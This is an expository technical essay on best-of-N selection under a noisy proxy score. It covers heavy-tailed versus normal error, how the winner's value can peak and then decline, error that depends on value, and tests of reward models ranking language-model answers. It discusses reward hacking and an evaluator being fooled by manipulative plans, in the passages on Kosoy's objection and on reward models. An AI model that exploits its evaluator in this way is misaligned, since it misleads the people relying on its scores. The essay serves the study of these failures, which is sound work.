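A foundation with money for one project can score N proposals and fund the top one instead of setting a threshold in advance. The runner-up's score then serves as the threshold. Assume the candidates are independent and there are no ties. If we know only the runner-up's score t, all we know about the winner is that it scored above t, so the winner is a random draw from all the candidates that would score above t. The winner's expected value is therefore the average of E[V | U > t] over the distribution of t.

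If scores are unbounded, the runner-up's score grows without bound as N increases, so the limiting results already derived for thresholds also apply to best of N. When selecting by a threshold leads to catastrophic Goodhart in the sense of Kwa and colleagues, a large enough N does too. If error is independent of value, the winner is on average at least as good as a candidate picked at random, because the same is true of candidates selected by any threshold.

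The limits don't say which N is best, and N is what the selector chooses and pays for.

### An average over score quantiles

Let q(u) be the expected value of a candidate at quantile u of the score distribution, meaning that a share u of all candidates score lower. This candidate wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates can be the winner, and a random candidate's quantile is uniform between 0 and 1. Writing w(N) for the winner's expected value, we get

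w(N) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

So w(N) is a weighted average of expected value across the quantiles, and N affects only the weights. With one candidate, all quantiles count equally. With two, the top half of the distribution gets three quarters of the weight. At N = 64, 47% of the weight lies above the 99th percentile, and at N = 1,000, 63% lies above the 99.9th.

Gui and colleagues call this identity standard and credit the set-up to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The identity holds whatever the relationship between value and error. It also shows that only the ranking of the scores matters, so taking logarithms of positive scores would give them a much lighter tail but leave the choice of candidate unchanged.

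Real scores often tie, for instance when reviewers give whole numbers from 0 to 10. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for this case when value is 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random. As N grows, the winner's expected value, w(N), tends to the share of good candidates among those with the top score. Suppose 2% of proposals score 10 and 70% of those are good. With 200 proposals, there is a 98% chance that at least one scores 10, so w(N) is close to 0.70 and a larger N hardly changes it.

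### Five candidates or a thousand

The table gives the winner's expected value in the running example, where value is 0 or 1 and the three errors have the same variance. The percentage in brackets is the winner's average error divided by its average score.

| N | Pareto error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (75%) | 0.50 (63%) | 0.50 (0%) |
| 2 | 0.71 (71%) | 0.67 (65%) | 0.65 (39%) |
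| 5 | 0.83 (73%) | 0.76 (71%) | 0.79 (52%) |
| 10 | 0.81 (78%) | 0.76 (76%) | 0.86 (57%) |
| 100 | 0.68 (90%) | 0.76 (85%) | 0.96 (68%) |
| 1,000 | 0.59 (96%) | 0.76 (89%) | 0.98 (73%) |

With Pareto error, choosing from five candidates gives the best winner, and choosing from a thousand gives a worse winner than choosing from two. With five candidates, the winner is also better under Pareto error than under either of the light-tailed errors.

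The percentage of the winning score that is error is a poor guide to whether selection is working. With normal error and a thousand candidates, nearly three quarters of the winning score is error, but the winner is worth 1 in 98% of contests. The percentages also depend on the average error, which is 1.5 for the Pareto, 0.87 for the exponential and 0 for the normal, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

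The formula for the exponential column is w(N) = 0.76 · (1 − 0.342ᴺ). A candidate scores below 1 with probability 0.342, and is then worth 0. A candidate that scores above 1 is worth 1 with probability 0.76, however far above 1 it scores. Once at least one candidate scores above 1, which is almost certain with ten, further candidates make no difference.

The shape of q explains the peak in the Pareto column. Every candidate worth 1 scores at least 2, so q is 0 up to a score of 2 (the 44th percentile). It then jumps to 0.94 and falls to 0.84 at a score of 3 (the 92nd percentile), 0.71 at a score of 5 (the 98.8th) and 0.60 at a score of 10 (the 99.9th). With only a few candidates, the winning score is already unlikely to be below 2. Adding more moves the winning score into the range where q is lower.

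In the same example, a threshold at 2 gave a higher expected value, 0.89, because it accepts candidates with scores just above the jump as readily as those with the highest scores. The best-of-N rule always takes the highest score, even when a slightly lower score would indicate a higher value.

Instead of picking the best of N, a selector can draw candidates one at a time and keep the first whose score passes a threshold, a method called rejection sampling. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, rejection sampling does better than best of N for the same average number of draws, and that both approach the same limit. Normal error fits this pattern: a threshold that 1 candidate in 85 passes gives an expected value of 0.97, compared with about 0.96 for the best of 85. With Pareto error the order is reversed, at 0.66 for the threshold and about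 0.69 for the best of 85. The best of 85 often scores below the threshold, and with Pareto error those winners are better on average than candidates that pass it.

### What one more candidate adds

An extra candidate matters only if it beats the current winner. For a given quantile u, the current winner is below u and the newcomer above it with probability u^N (1 − u). Gui and colleagues add up the changes in q that the newcomer jumps across, which gives

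w(N + 1) − w(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dq(u).

The factor u^N (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1). With about 99 candidates, a rise or fall in q near the 99th percentile therefore matters most to the decision to add another.

In the Pareto example, the integral is the gain from the jump at quantile 0.44 minus the loss from the decline above it. The gain is 0.232 and the loss is 0.022 when going from one candidate to two. From five to six, the gain is 0.0085 and the loss is 0.0099, so the sixth candidate is the first to make the result worse.

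No later candidate can undo this harm. Gui and colleagues prove that w(N) never has more turning points than q. In particular, if q rises and then falls, so does w(N), and a selector who stops at the first decline has found the best N. (This assumes that the selector knows w(N) exactly. In data, a small decline may be noise.)

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that for any bounded value, w(N) either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The earlier example of the reviewer who is careless with one proposal in ten is a counterexample. The winner's expected value is 0.50 for one proposal, about 0.85 for ten, 0.65 for a hundred and 0.70 for a thousand, so it rises, falls and rises again. With a hundred proposals, the winner is usually one that she reviewed carelessly. That is still true with a thousand, but the winning scores are now high enough for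 the normal tail to favour candidates worth 1. A selector who sees one decline can conclude that a slightly larger N is worse, but needs to know more about q to rule out a later recovery.

### How far ahead the winner is

When errors are heavy-tailed, the largest error is often much larger than the others. For Pareto errors with index a, the largest is more than r times the second-largest with probability r⁻ᵃ. With a = 3, the largest is more than twice the second-largest in one selection out of eight, and more than 1.26 times as large in half of them. With a = 1, it is more than twice as large in half of all selections.

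For an exact Pareto distribution, this probability is the same for every N from 2 upwards. Klebanov, Kakosyan and Karlova (2016), in *Outliers, the Law of Large Numbers, Index of Stability and Heavy Tails*, prove that it approaches the same value as N grows when the density only approaches a power law. They propose calling the largest observation an outlier when it exceeds the next largest by a chosen factor, rather than by the usual count of standard deviations from the mean.

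Ipsen, Maller and Resnick (2017), in *Ratios of Ordered Points of Point Processes with Regularly Varying Intensity Measures*, give the limiting distributions of the ratios further down the ranking for a related model with infinitely many points. These ratios are independent. The second-largest point is more than r times the third with probability r⁻²ᵃ, the third is more than r times the fourth with probability r⁻³ᵃ, and so on. With a = 3, the second is more than twice the third in one case out of 64, so the largest error stands out much more than the next few. If the tail is lighter than every power law, the ratios all tend to 1.

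When each candidate's value is either 0 or 1, the difference between the two largest errors matters more than their ratio. If the largest error exceeds the second-largest by more than 1, the candidate with that error wins regardless of the values, so the winner's value is a random draw. With Pareto error, this happens in 23% of contests among five candidates, 51% among a hundred and 72% among a thousand. In the other contests, value can still affect who wins.

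For Pareto errors, the average gap between the two largest grows from 0.8 points among five candidates to 4.5 among a thousand. For exponential errors it is 0.87 at every N, and for normal errors it shrinks from 0.58 to about 0.25. Because the largest normal errors are so close together, a one-point difference in value is usually enough to change the order, so value determines the winner more often as N grows.

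A large gap between the winner's score and the others isn't enough to tell whether selection has failed, since a heavy-tailed value could produce the same gap. If value is bounded, a gap wider than its range can't occur without error, but the winner's value is still unknown.

### How fast the winner returns to average

The winning score grows in proportion to N^(1/a). *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the median of the largest of N Pareto draws, which is about (N/ln 2)^(1/a) when the minimum is 1. With a = 3, this median is 11.3 for a thousand draws, and it doubles when N is multiplied by eight.

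At a high score s, the expected value exceeds E[V] by about (a + 1) · Var(V)/s. (For candidates above a threshold s, the factor was a instead of a + 1.) Gui and colleagues average this over the winner's possible scores. For a Pareto error with minimum 1, the result is

w(N) − E[V] ≈ (a + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/a) · Var(V) · N^(−1/a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and here stays between 0.88 and 1 for a above 1. In the example, the advantage is about 0.893/N^(1/3). That gives 0.589 for a thousand candidates, against an exact figure of 0.588, but it gives 0.91 for ten, where the exact figure is 0.81. The formula describes the return to average and is no use for finding the peak.

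Halving the remaining advantage takes 2ᵃ times as many candidates, which is 8 times as many when a = 3, about a thousand times when a = 10, and about a billion times when a = 30. The advantage shrinks more slowly for lighter power laws because the winning candidate's error grows more slowly as candidates are added, so a unit of value still affects the odds of winning at larger N.

They also start to return later. A Student-t density looks roughly normal in the middle, where a higher score does indicate higher value. With ν degrees of freedom and scale σ, this range ends at an error of σ√ν. Larger errors become rarer as ν grows, so it takes more candidates before the winner is likely to have one. Gui and colleagues estimate the best N as one divided by the chance of such an error, which gives 4, 11 and 26 for 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. Exact calculations for a value of 0 or 1, with scales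 of 1 and 3, give 5, 11 and 22 to 24. The Pareto example also has an index of 3 but peaks at five candidates, because a Pareto density has no such middle range.

When errors are stretched exponential, the winner's advantage shrinks more slowly than under any power law. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the expected maximum of N such errors, with shape k below 1, grows only like (ln N)^(1/k). For k = 1/2, increasing the number of candidates from a thousand to a million multiplies the largest error by about four, compared with ten for a Pareto error with index 3. At this k, the winner's advantage falls roughly in proportion to 1/ln N, so it halves when the number of candidates is squared. Catastrophic Goodhart is still the limit as N grows, but few selectors would ever get close to it.

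Selection with normal error also approaches its limit slowly. In the example, the chance that the winner is worth 0 falls more slowly than any negative power of N, from 4% with a hundred candidates to 2% with a thousand.

### Simulated contests

Gui and colleagues simulated contests to see where the turn appears. In their main set of simulations, value was uniform with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They used nine kinds of error: normal, Laplace, Student-t with 30, 10, 6, 4, 3 or 2.5 degrees of freedom, and one that scaled with value. They set the size of each error so that the correlation between value and score was 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. For each of the 54 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and measured the winner's average value at 18 values of N from 1 to 512.

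They counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear after allowing for picking the peak from the data. By this standard, 24 combinations had a downturn, 20 were still at their highest at N = 512, and 10 levelled off or were inconclusive. The downturns occurred with Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, at all six correlations.

Errors with 10 degrees of freedom were at the transition. With 30, the selected candidate kept improving throughout, although in theory it too must eventually return to average. By N = 512, the factor N^(−1/ν) has fallen to 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom but only to 0.81 for 30. With this many candidates, an error with 30 degrees of freedom is, for practical purposes, normally distributed.

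A higher correlation moved the peak to a larger N but did not remove it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the best N rose from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95, and the fall from the peak to N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of value. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at 128 and the fall was 0.02. When errors are smaller relative to value, only rarer errors are large enough to mislead, and it takes more candidates to produce them. A selector who improves the score's overall accuracy can therefore safely use a larger N, but can't raise N indefinitely unless the tail of the error distribution also changes.

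Gui and colleagues repeated the 54 combinations with other distributions of value. They found 28 downturns when value was either 0 or 1, and 17 when it was normally distributed. A normally distributed value has no upper limit, so the best of many candidates have more value to outweigh an error, and the downturn comes later.

These simulations test the mathematics under its own assumptions. They make it plausible that a few dozen candidates can be too many when errors are very heavy-tailed, but they can't show how often real scores have such errors.

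### What N draws cannot reveal

A selector can look for the best N by increasing it until the winners stop improving. This works for a peak within the range tried, but it can't rule out a decline at larger N.

Suppose two scoring methods have the same q except among the top share δ of candidates, where one of them is defective. The winner comes from that top share with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which is at most Nδ. Gui and colleagues conclude that the two values of w(N) differ by at most this probability times the range of possible values. If the defect is in the top 1 in 10,000, the winner comes from the defective region about 1% of the time with 100 candidates and 63% of the time with 10,000.

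The same reasoning applies to rare faults in scoring. In an earlier example, the error was normal for 999 candidates in 1,000 and Pareto for the rest. A contest of 32 includes a Pareto error only 3% of the time, so w(32) is within 0.03 of its value under purely normal error. Yet as N grows, w(N) eventually returns to 0.5 under the mixed error, while it rises to 1 under purely normal error. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to some N, there is another that is arbitrarily close to it over that range but eventually returns to average.

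Running more contests of the same size makes the estimate of w(N) more precise at that N but doesn't extend it to other values of N. 500 contests of 32 contain 16,000 candidates, about 16 of them with Pareto errors. Someone who checked the true values of the highest-scoring candidates across all the contests might notice the problem. But pooling the contests assumes that errors have the same distribution in each one, which may be false if some problems are harder to judge than others.

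Dorner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for candidates whose value is either 0 or 1. They plot the share of good candidates that pass a threshold against the share of bad ones that pass, as the threshold varies. The lenient end of this curve determines how selection performs with few draws, and the strict end determines how it performs with many. Little about either end can be inferred from the other. For rejection sampling, they show that any results up to a given number of draws are generally consistent with both an eventual success rate of 0 and one of 1. Assuming that a higher score never indicates lower value narrows the eventual rate only to between the current rate and 1. They prove that extrapolation is also impossible for best of N.

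Forecasts therefore depend on assumptions about the tail. Iyengar fits a detailed model of candidates and scores to a small labelled sample, typically 8 to 64 candidates per task, and uses it to predict results for much larger N. This method predicts better than extending a fitted power law in some settings, but not when the rule is to pick the candidate with the highest score.

### How many candidates are enough

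In the Pareto example, a modest N captures most of the benefit of selection. Adding a second candidate provides 63% of the greatest possible gain, and any N from 3 to 10 gives an expected value within 0.04 of the best. With exponential error, five candidates are nearly as good as any larger number.

With normal error, increasing the number of candidates from five to a hundred raises the expected value from 0.79 to 0.96. With Pareto error, the same increase lowers it by 0.16. A selector who doesn't know which error applies therefore risks losing about the same amount with either choice. Ten candidates would be a reasonable compromise, with an expected value 0.02 below that of five if the error is Pareto and 0.09 below that of a hundred if it is normal.

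A "modest" N can also vary widely. The best N was 5 in the Pareto example and 128 for one of the Student-t errors, and it can be larger still when the heavy-tailed errors are rare. It depends roughly on how many candidates it takes before one is likely to have an error from the part of the tail where higher scores stop indicating higher value.

The intuition fails altogether when value also has a heavy enough tail. If value has tail index 3.5 and error has tail index 3, the winner's expected value grows like N^(1/6), so multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand roughly triples it. As with thresholds, this growth comes from rare successes, so a foundation that runs a single contest will probably see no benefit from the extra candidates.

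## When error depends on value

Most of the results so far about expected value assume that error is independent of value. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to this assumption in a comment on Kwa and Thomas's post because she doesn't expect a proxy's failures to behave like independent noise. She argues that people usually adopt a proxy because it tracks value well in ordinary cases, and that it fails in others, where it may be unrelated to value or even negatively correlated with it. For example, smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Similarly, an expert judge can ordinarily form a good opinion of a research plan, but not of one containing superhumanly clever manipulation.

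Kwa and Thomas concede most of this. Any score can be written as U = V + X by defining X as U − V, but they grant that an error defined this way may not be a natural quantity. As an exercise, they also ask readers to find an evaluator who is unbiased at every level of value but whose favourite plans are worse than random ones.

In a simple example, proposals are worth 0 or 1 with equal odds. The reviewer gives every proposal worth 1 a score of exactly 1, while her errors on proposals worth 0 are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every score above 1 therefore belongs to a proposal worth 0. The highest-scoring of three proposals is worth 1 with probability 0.71, the highest-scoring of ten with probability 0.44, and the highest-scoring of a hundred with probability about 1 in 4,000. If her errors were independent of value, selecting the highest score would never be worse than selecting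 at random.

Dependence between error and value can affect whether an unusually large sum is still probably due to a single term, and whether the candidates with large errors tend to have high or low value.

### Terms with a shared cause

A reviewer's errors on ten criteria may share a cause, such as persuasive writing that makes a proposal look better on all of them. Foss and Richards (2010), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, study terms that become independent once the common factor is fixed. For two terms, they start from

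Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) = Pr(X₁ > x) + Pr(X₂ > x) − P₂(x) + P₁(x),

where P₂(x) is the chance that both terms exceed x, and P₁(x) is the chance that neither does but their sum does. The single-big-jump principle holds if both corrections are negligible compared with Pr(X₁ > x). If only P₁ is negligible, a large sum still contains a term above x, but it may contain two.

The principle fails completely under perfect dependence. If X₁ and X₂ are the same Pareto variable with index 3, their sum exceeds x whenever that variable exceeds x/2, which is 8 times as likely as exceeding x. Then P₂ equals T(x) and P₁ equals 7T(x).

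For weaker dependence, Foss and Richards prove that the principle still holds if the common factor can't raise the chance of a large term too much. Each term must have a tail proportional to the same subexponential tail T(x). Given the factor, the chance that a term exceeds x may be at most r(x) · T(x), where r(x) can grow only slowly. The chance may exceed this limit for some values of the factor, provided that those values are rare enough compared with a single jump.

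One of their examples adds the same random shock to every term. If the shock has a lighter power-law tail than the individual parts, the principle holds. If its tail is heavier, all the terms become large together. With ten terms and a shock of tail index 3, a shock of x/10 is enough to bring the total to x, so the one-jump approximation is about 100 times too small. The large total still has one underlying cause, but someone checking the ten items would find ten errors of similar size and no outlier.

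In another example, both terms have the tail e^(−xᵏ), with the same random shape k. The principle holds if k is uniform between some positive minimum and a maximum. It fails if k is uniform between 0 and 1, because values near 0 make both terms likely to be enormous. If one term exceeds a very high level x, the other also does with probability 0.22. (The published formula has this fraction upside down.) About one large sum in eight therefore contains two terms above x, and nearly all the rest contain one.

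The principle can hold even when terms are strongly correlated. For lognormal terms whose logarithms are jointly normal, it holds in the limit as long as none of the logarithms is determined by the others. But convergence can be slow. If two logarithms have a correlation of 0.9, then when one term exceeds its one-in-a-thousand level, the other exceeds that same level 44% of the time. At the one-in-a-million level, the figure is still 26%.

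Dependence can also cancel jumps. Foss and Richards construct a sequence in which a jump in one term makes the next term negative by at least as much. The sum of any number of terms is then no more likely to exceed x than a single jump is. Foss and Richards therefore add a condition that rules out such cancellation when terms can be negative.

Their most useful result for selection allows any dependence between the terms. Suppose X is subexponential and h(x) is the slowly growing cut-off used to derive the principle. If the probability that another positive term exceeds h(x) is negligible compared with T(x), the sum of the two has the same tail as X in the limit. A bounded value meets this condition, so when the error is subexponential, the chance of a very high score is close to the chance of an equally large error. This determines how often very high scores occur, but not which candidates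 get them.

### Which candidates have the large errors

Let T(x | v) be the chance that the error exceeds x for a candidate of value v. Bayes' rule then gives

E[V | U > t] = E[V · T(t − V | V)] / E[T(t − V | V)].

When the error is independent of the value, changing the value only shifts the point at which the error's tail function is evaluated. If the error depends on the value, the tail function can also change, and selecting scores above a very high threshold then favours the values at which huge errors are most common.

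Suppose that value is bounded and that the error has a power-law tail with the same index a at every value, but a scale c(v) that depends on value. At high thresholds, the shift by v no longer matters, and each value has a weight proportional to c(v)ᵃ. In the earlier example with values of 0 and 1 and Pareto errors of index 3, if errors are 20% larger on worthless proposals, those proposals have 1.2³, or about 1.73, times the weight of good ones, and expected value tends to 0.37 instead of 0.5. If errors are 20% larger on good proposals instead, expected value tends to 0.63. Either limit can be lower than the expected value at a moderate threshold.

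Kosoy's objection fits the same framework. Suppose there are several kinds of candidate, and within each kind, error is heavy-tailed and independent of a bounded value. If one kind has errors with a smaller tail index than the rest, nearly all extreme scores come from that kind, however rare it is, so expected value at extreme scores tends to that kind's average. If that kind consists of manipulative plans with negative value, expected value becomes negative even though error is independent of value within every kind.

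### Normal errors with unequal spreads

With independent normal error, a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gui and colleagues show how easily dependence reverses this. They let the error be normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ(v) that depends on value. The log-likelihood of a score s at value v contains the terms

−s²/2σ(v)² + sv/σ(v)².

The first depends on the spread of the error and grows with s². The second contains the advantage of a higher value and grows only with s. At high enough scores, the value with the widest spread is therefore the most likely, however high or low it is. If a single value has the widest spread, expected value tends to that value, both for best of N and for a threshold. If that value is below average, the limit is worse than random selection.

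For example, a reviewer's error might be proportional to a proposal's true value V, so that her score is V(1 + ε) with ε normal. If values range from −2 to 1, the most harmful proposals have the widest errors, and the expected value of the proposals she selects tends to −2 as the score required for selection rises.

Gui and colleagues also simulated 12 cases in which value was uniform with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In six of them, the spread of the error rose with value, and the winner's value was highest at 512 candidates, the largest number tried. In the other six, the spread fell with value, and in four of these the winner's value clearly peaked and then fell as candidates were added. The largest fall from the peak was 1.94 standard deviations of value, which left the winner worse than a random candidate. In one of the four cases with a clear fall, rank accuracy, a measure of how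 well the score orders candidates overall, was still 0.83.

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, candidates' values follow a standard normal distribution, and only mediocre candidates, those with values between −1 and 1, are scored with error. Their errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large error than from a candidate worth 10, because candidates worth 10 are so rare. The expected value of a candidate given its score therefore stays bounded as the score rises.

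They give the limit as 0, but Bayes' rule gives 1. Among the mediocre candidates, the better ones need smaller errors to reach a given score, and with normal errors this advantage keeps growing as the score rises. Expected value is about 0.56 at a score of 10 and 0.89 at a score of 40, and it approaches 1, the top of the band. If the errors applied to values between −2 and −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is below average.

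If every candidate had independent normal error with the same distribution, expected value would grow without limit. Removing the errors of the best candidates makes the score more accurate but makes selection at the extreme much worse, because mediocre candidates can still get large positive errors and outscore the best candidates.

A different kind of dependence keeps the spread constant but lets value and error be correlated. For jointly normal value and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that expected value above a threshold t is close to

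t · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

They assume that value has the larger variance, which makes this positive, and conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both tails are light. This conclusion holds in their jointly normal case but not for light tails in general, as the example with unequal spreads shows. It also fails for jointly normal variables if the error has the larger variance and a sufficiently negative correlation with value. With standard deviations of 1 for value and 2 for error, and a correlation of −0.75, expected value is −1 at a score of 4 and keeps falling without limit as the score rises. This failure is easier to detect than the others because value and score are negatively correlated among unselected candidates too.

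### Driving value to its minimum

Even if the error has mean 0 and the same variance at every value, heavy tails allow still worse outcomes. In a construction of this kind by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the best possible value is 0, −V is exponential with mean 1, and the error's tail index falls from 4 at the best value towards 3 as value becomes more negative. As the selection threshold rises, this small difference in tail index outweighs the rarity of terrible candidates, and the expected value of those selected tends to minus infinity.

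The fall is very slow. Candidates worth −y have a frequency proportional to e^(−y), and the tail index of their errors is 3 + 1/(1 + y). Leaving out slower factors, their weight at a threshold t is proportional to

e^(−y) · t^(−1/(1 + y)).

This is largest when 1 + y is √(ln t), so expected value falls roughly like −√(ln t). Squaring the threshold makes expected value only about 1.4 times as negative, while roughly squaring the share of candidates that pass. The theorem shows that matching the mean and variance of errors at every value gives no protection in principle, but the example would do little harm at practical thresholds.

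El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a more natural way for large errors and terrible values to coincide. A score may have a limited range while the consequences of a choice do not. A proposal that scores 10 but is worth −1,000 has an error of 1,010, so the largest errors occur mostly where value is lowest. They call this part speculative, since their theorems for independent error don't cover it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a faster decline. Their value is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0, and candidates of low value tend to have large errors. In terms of the tail index a and the minimum error η, the chance that a candidate of value v has an error above x is

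T(x | v) = exp(−v · ((x/η)ᵃ − 1)) for x ≥ η.

Averaged over all values, the error has an ordinary Pareto distribution with index a. The expected value of candidates above a high threshold t is about (η/t)ᵃ, which tends to 0 as t grows. With η = 1 and t = 100, the expected value is about 10⁻⁶ for a = 3 and 10⁻¹² for a = 6.

They conclude that lighter tails make value fall faster, the reverse of what one would expect from the results for independent errors. But the chance of passing the threshold is also about (η/t)ᵃ. When the best one in a million candidates pass, their expected value is therefore about one in a million for every a. The reason is that the error can be generated as

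X = η · (1 + E/V)^(1/a),

where E is exponential with mean 1 and independent of value. Changing a stretches or compresses the scale of the errors, but the candidate with the largest E/V always has the largest error. The faster decline that they describe is per point of score, and it disappears when selection is measured by the number of candidates compared.

### Correct and incorrect answers

When a candidate is either right or wrong, two score distributions describe how error depends on value, one for correct candidates and one for incorrect candidates. They need not have the same shape. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) use this description in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* to study how to select among a language model's answers. Best of N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

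Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers are both normally distributed. Going from one answer to two helps if correct answers have the higher mean score. With very many answers, the top-scoring one almost always comes from the group with the wider spread, and the means matter only if the spreads are equal. This gives four typical patterns as the number of answers, N, grows.

| | Correct answers have the higher mean | Incorrect answers have the higher mean |
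|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the wider spread | success keeps rising towards 1 | success falls at first, then rises towards 1 |
| Incorrect answers have the wider spread | success rises at first, then falls towards 0 | success keeps falling towards 0 |

The lower left pattern is the dangerous one, because a test with few answers looks encouraging. To estimate where it turns, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the largest of N normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Setting this equal for correct and incorrect answers gives

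N* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 · (spread gap)²)),

where the spread gap is the difference between the two standard deviations. If the mean gap is 1, a spread gap of 0.5 gives about 7 answers and a spread gap of 0.25 gives about 3,000. Halving the spread gap raises N* to the fourth power, so a small mistake in measuring the spreads can change the estimate enormously.

As Yano and colleagues note, the formula gives a rough scale for the crossover, not the best N. The two can differ greatly. The next table compares N* with exact calculations for the case where correct and incorrect answers are equally numerous on average and the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1.

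| Standard deviation for incorrect answers | N* | Best N | Success at best N | N beyond which random choice is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 0.65 | about 60 |
| 1.25 | about 3,000 | about 30 | 0.74 | over 40,000 |

In the second row, N* is about 100 times the best N. The winner's success rate declines gradually after the peak and is still 0.63 at 3,000 answers. It declines much faster with the wider spread, falling to 0.45 at 100 answers and 0.21 at 1,000.

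These numbers also show that average scores matter little when selection is strong. In the first row, a correct answer outscores an incorrect one 71% of the time, but an answer that scores above 3.5 is more likely to be incorrect than correct. With a thousand answers, the highest score is nearly always above 3.5.

Even when correct answers have the wider spread of scores, success rises more slowly with N than it would with a perfect judge. A perfect judge fails only if no answer is correct, and the chance of that falls exponentially as N grows. Yano and colleagues find that when answers are selected by normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls only as a power of N. For example, if the standard deviation is 1.5 for correct answers and 1 for incorrect ones, their formula gives a failure rate of roughly 1/N. A direct calculation gives a somewhat faster fall, roughly as N^(−1.25), because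 each incorrect answer has a probability of about N^(−2.25) of reaching the typical best correct score, and there are on the order of N incorrect answers.

They regard an exact balance between correct and incorrect answers in the limit as very rare, since for normal scores it requires identical distributions. It is much less unusual for power-law scores. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers have the same tail index, the winner is correct with a fixed probability in the limit, even if the means and scales differ. Independent power-law error is one such case, with equal scales.

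### When good candidates are easier to verify

Dependence between error and value can also help. Kwa and Thomas point out that very good plans may sometimes be easier to evaluate, giving the example of formal proofs, which a computer can check efficiently. They accept that having good reason to expect this kind of dependence is an alternative to making errors light-tailed.

Selection can still fail when the scores for good candidates are accurate. The reviewer at the start of this section judged every good proposal perfectly but chose badly from a hundred because her errors on worthless proposals were large. A proof checker is useful mainly because it rejects invalid proofs. If it scores valid proofs 1 and everything else 0, the winner is valid whenever any candidate is valid. If a persuasive but unchecked argument can outscore a checked proof, adding candidates makes such an argument more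 likely to win.

Large errors on good candidates do less harm, and in extreme cases they help. If a reviewer can tell that a proposal is poor but is very unsure how good the promising ones are, the highest scores go to promising proposals that she has overrated. This was the pattern in the six simulations by Gui and colleagues in which more candidates kept helping. The top scores are badly inflated, but a foundation can choose a good proposal without an accurate estimate of how good it is.

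### Results that survive dependence

The general results for best of N, such as the limit on its turning points, don't require error to be independent of value, because they depend only on the expected value at each score quantile.

Under heavy-tailed error, the average value of candidates with extreme scores still returns approximately to the overall average if error depends only mildly on value. Suppose value is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the chances of a large error at the two values never differ by more than a factor of K. If these errors are long-tailed, the share of candidates with value 1 among those with extreme scores eventually lies between 1/(1 + K) and K/(1 + K) as the score threshold rises. With K = 2, this is between a third and two thirds.

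Normal errors offer no such protection, because even a small difference in spread changes the relative odds of a large error by a factor that grows without limit as the error gets larger. If one group's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and another's 1.1, the second group is about 10 times as likely to have an error above 5, and more than 6,000 times as likely to have one above 10. A higher score can therefore lower expected value, and selection can be worse than random.

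When error depends on value, Kwa and Thomas's advice to make errors light-tailed therefore needs a further condition, that large errors be no more common among poor candidates than among good ones. The scores Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments with language models had found that strong selection reduced value. They suspect that dependence between error and value explains this. They suggest looking for ways to build scoring models whose errors are unrelated to what people want, so that the answers with the largest errors are no worse than the rest.

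## What happens when real candidates are ranked by a proxy

Independent error never makes the top-scoring candidates worse on average than random ones, so if they are worse, error must depend on value. Checking whether they are worse requires measuring value separately from the score. Much of the evidence comes from language models, because computers can easily mark answers to mathematics and programming problems.

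### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

A reward model is trained to score another model's answers, usually by predicting which ones people would prefer. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on a public collection of answers by four language models. The questions cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, academic knowledge, instruction following and Python programming, with about 500 questions per task and 32 answers per question. Each answer is either correct or incorrect.

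This gives 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. For each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers to each question with that of all 32. The table shows the six pairs, all in programming, in which the top four were correct less often than average. Rank accuracy is 0.5 for a random ranking, and a best N of 1 means that picking an answer at random works better than selecting by score at any larger N.

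| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four against all 32, in percentage points | Best N | Loss from best N to 32, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

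After correction for the number of tests, the evidence of harm is statistically clear for four of the six models, all except Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B. Only Eurus-7B shows a clear rise followed by a fall.

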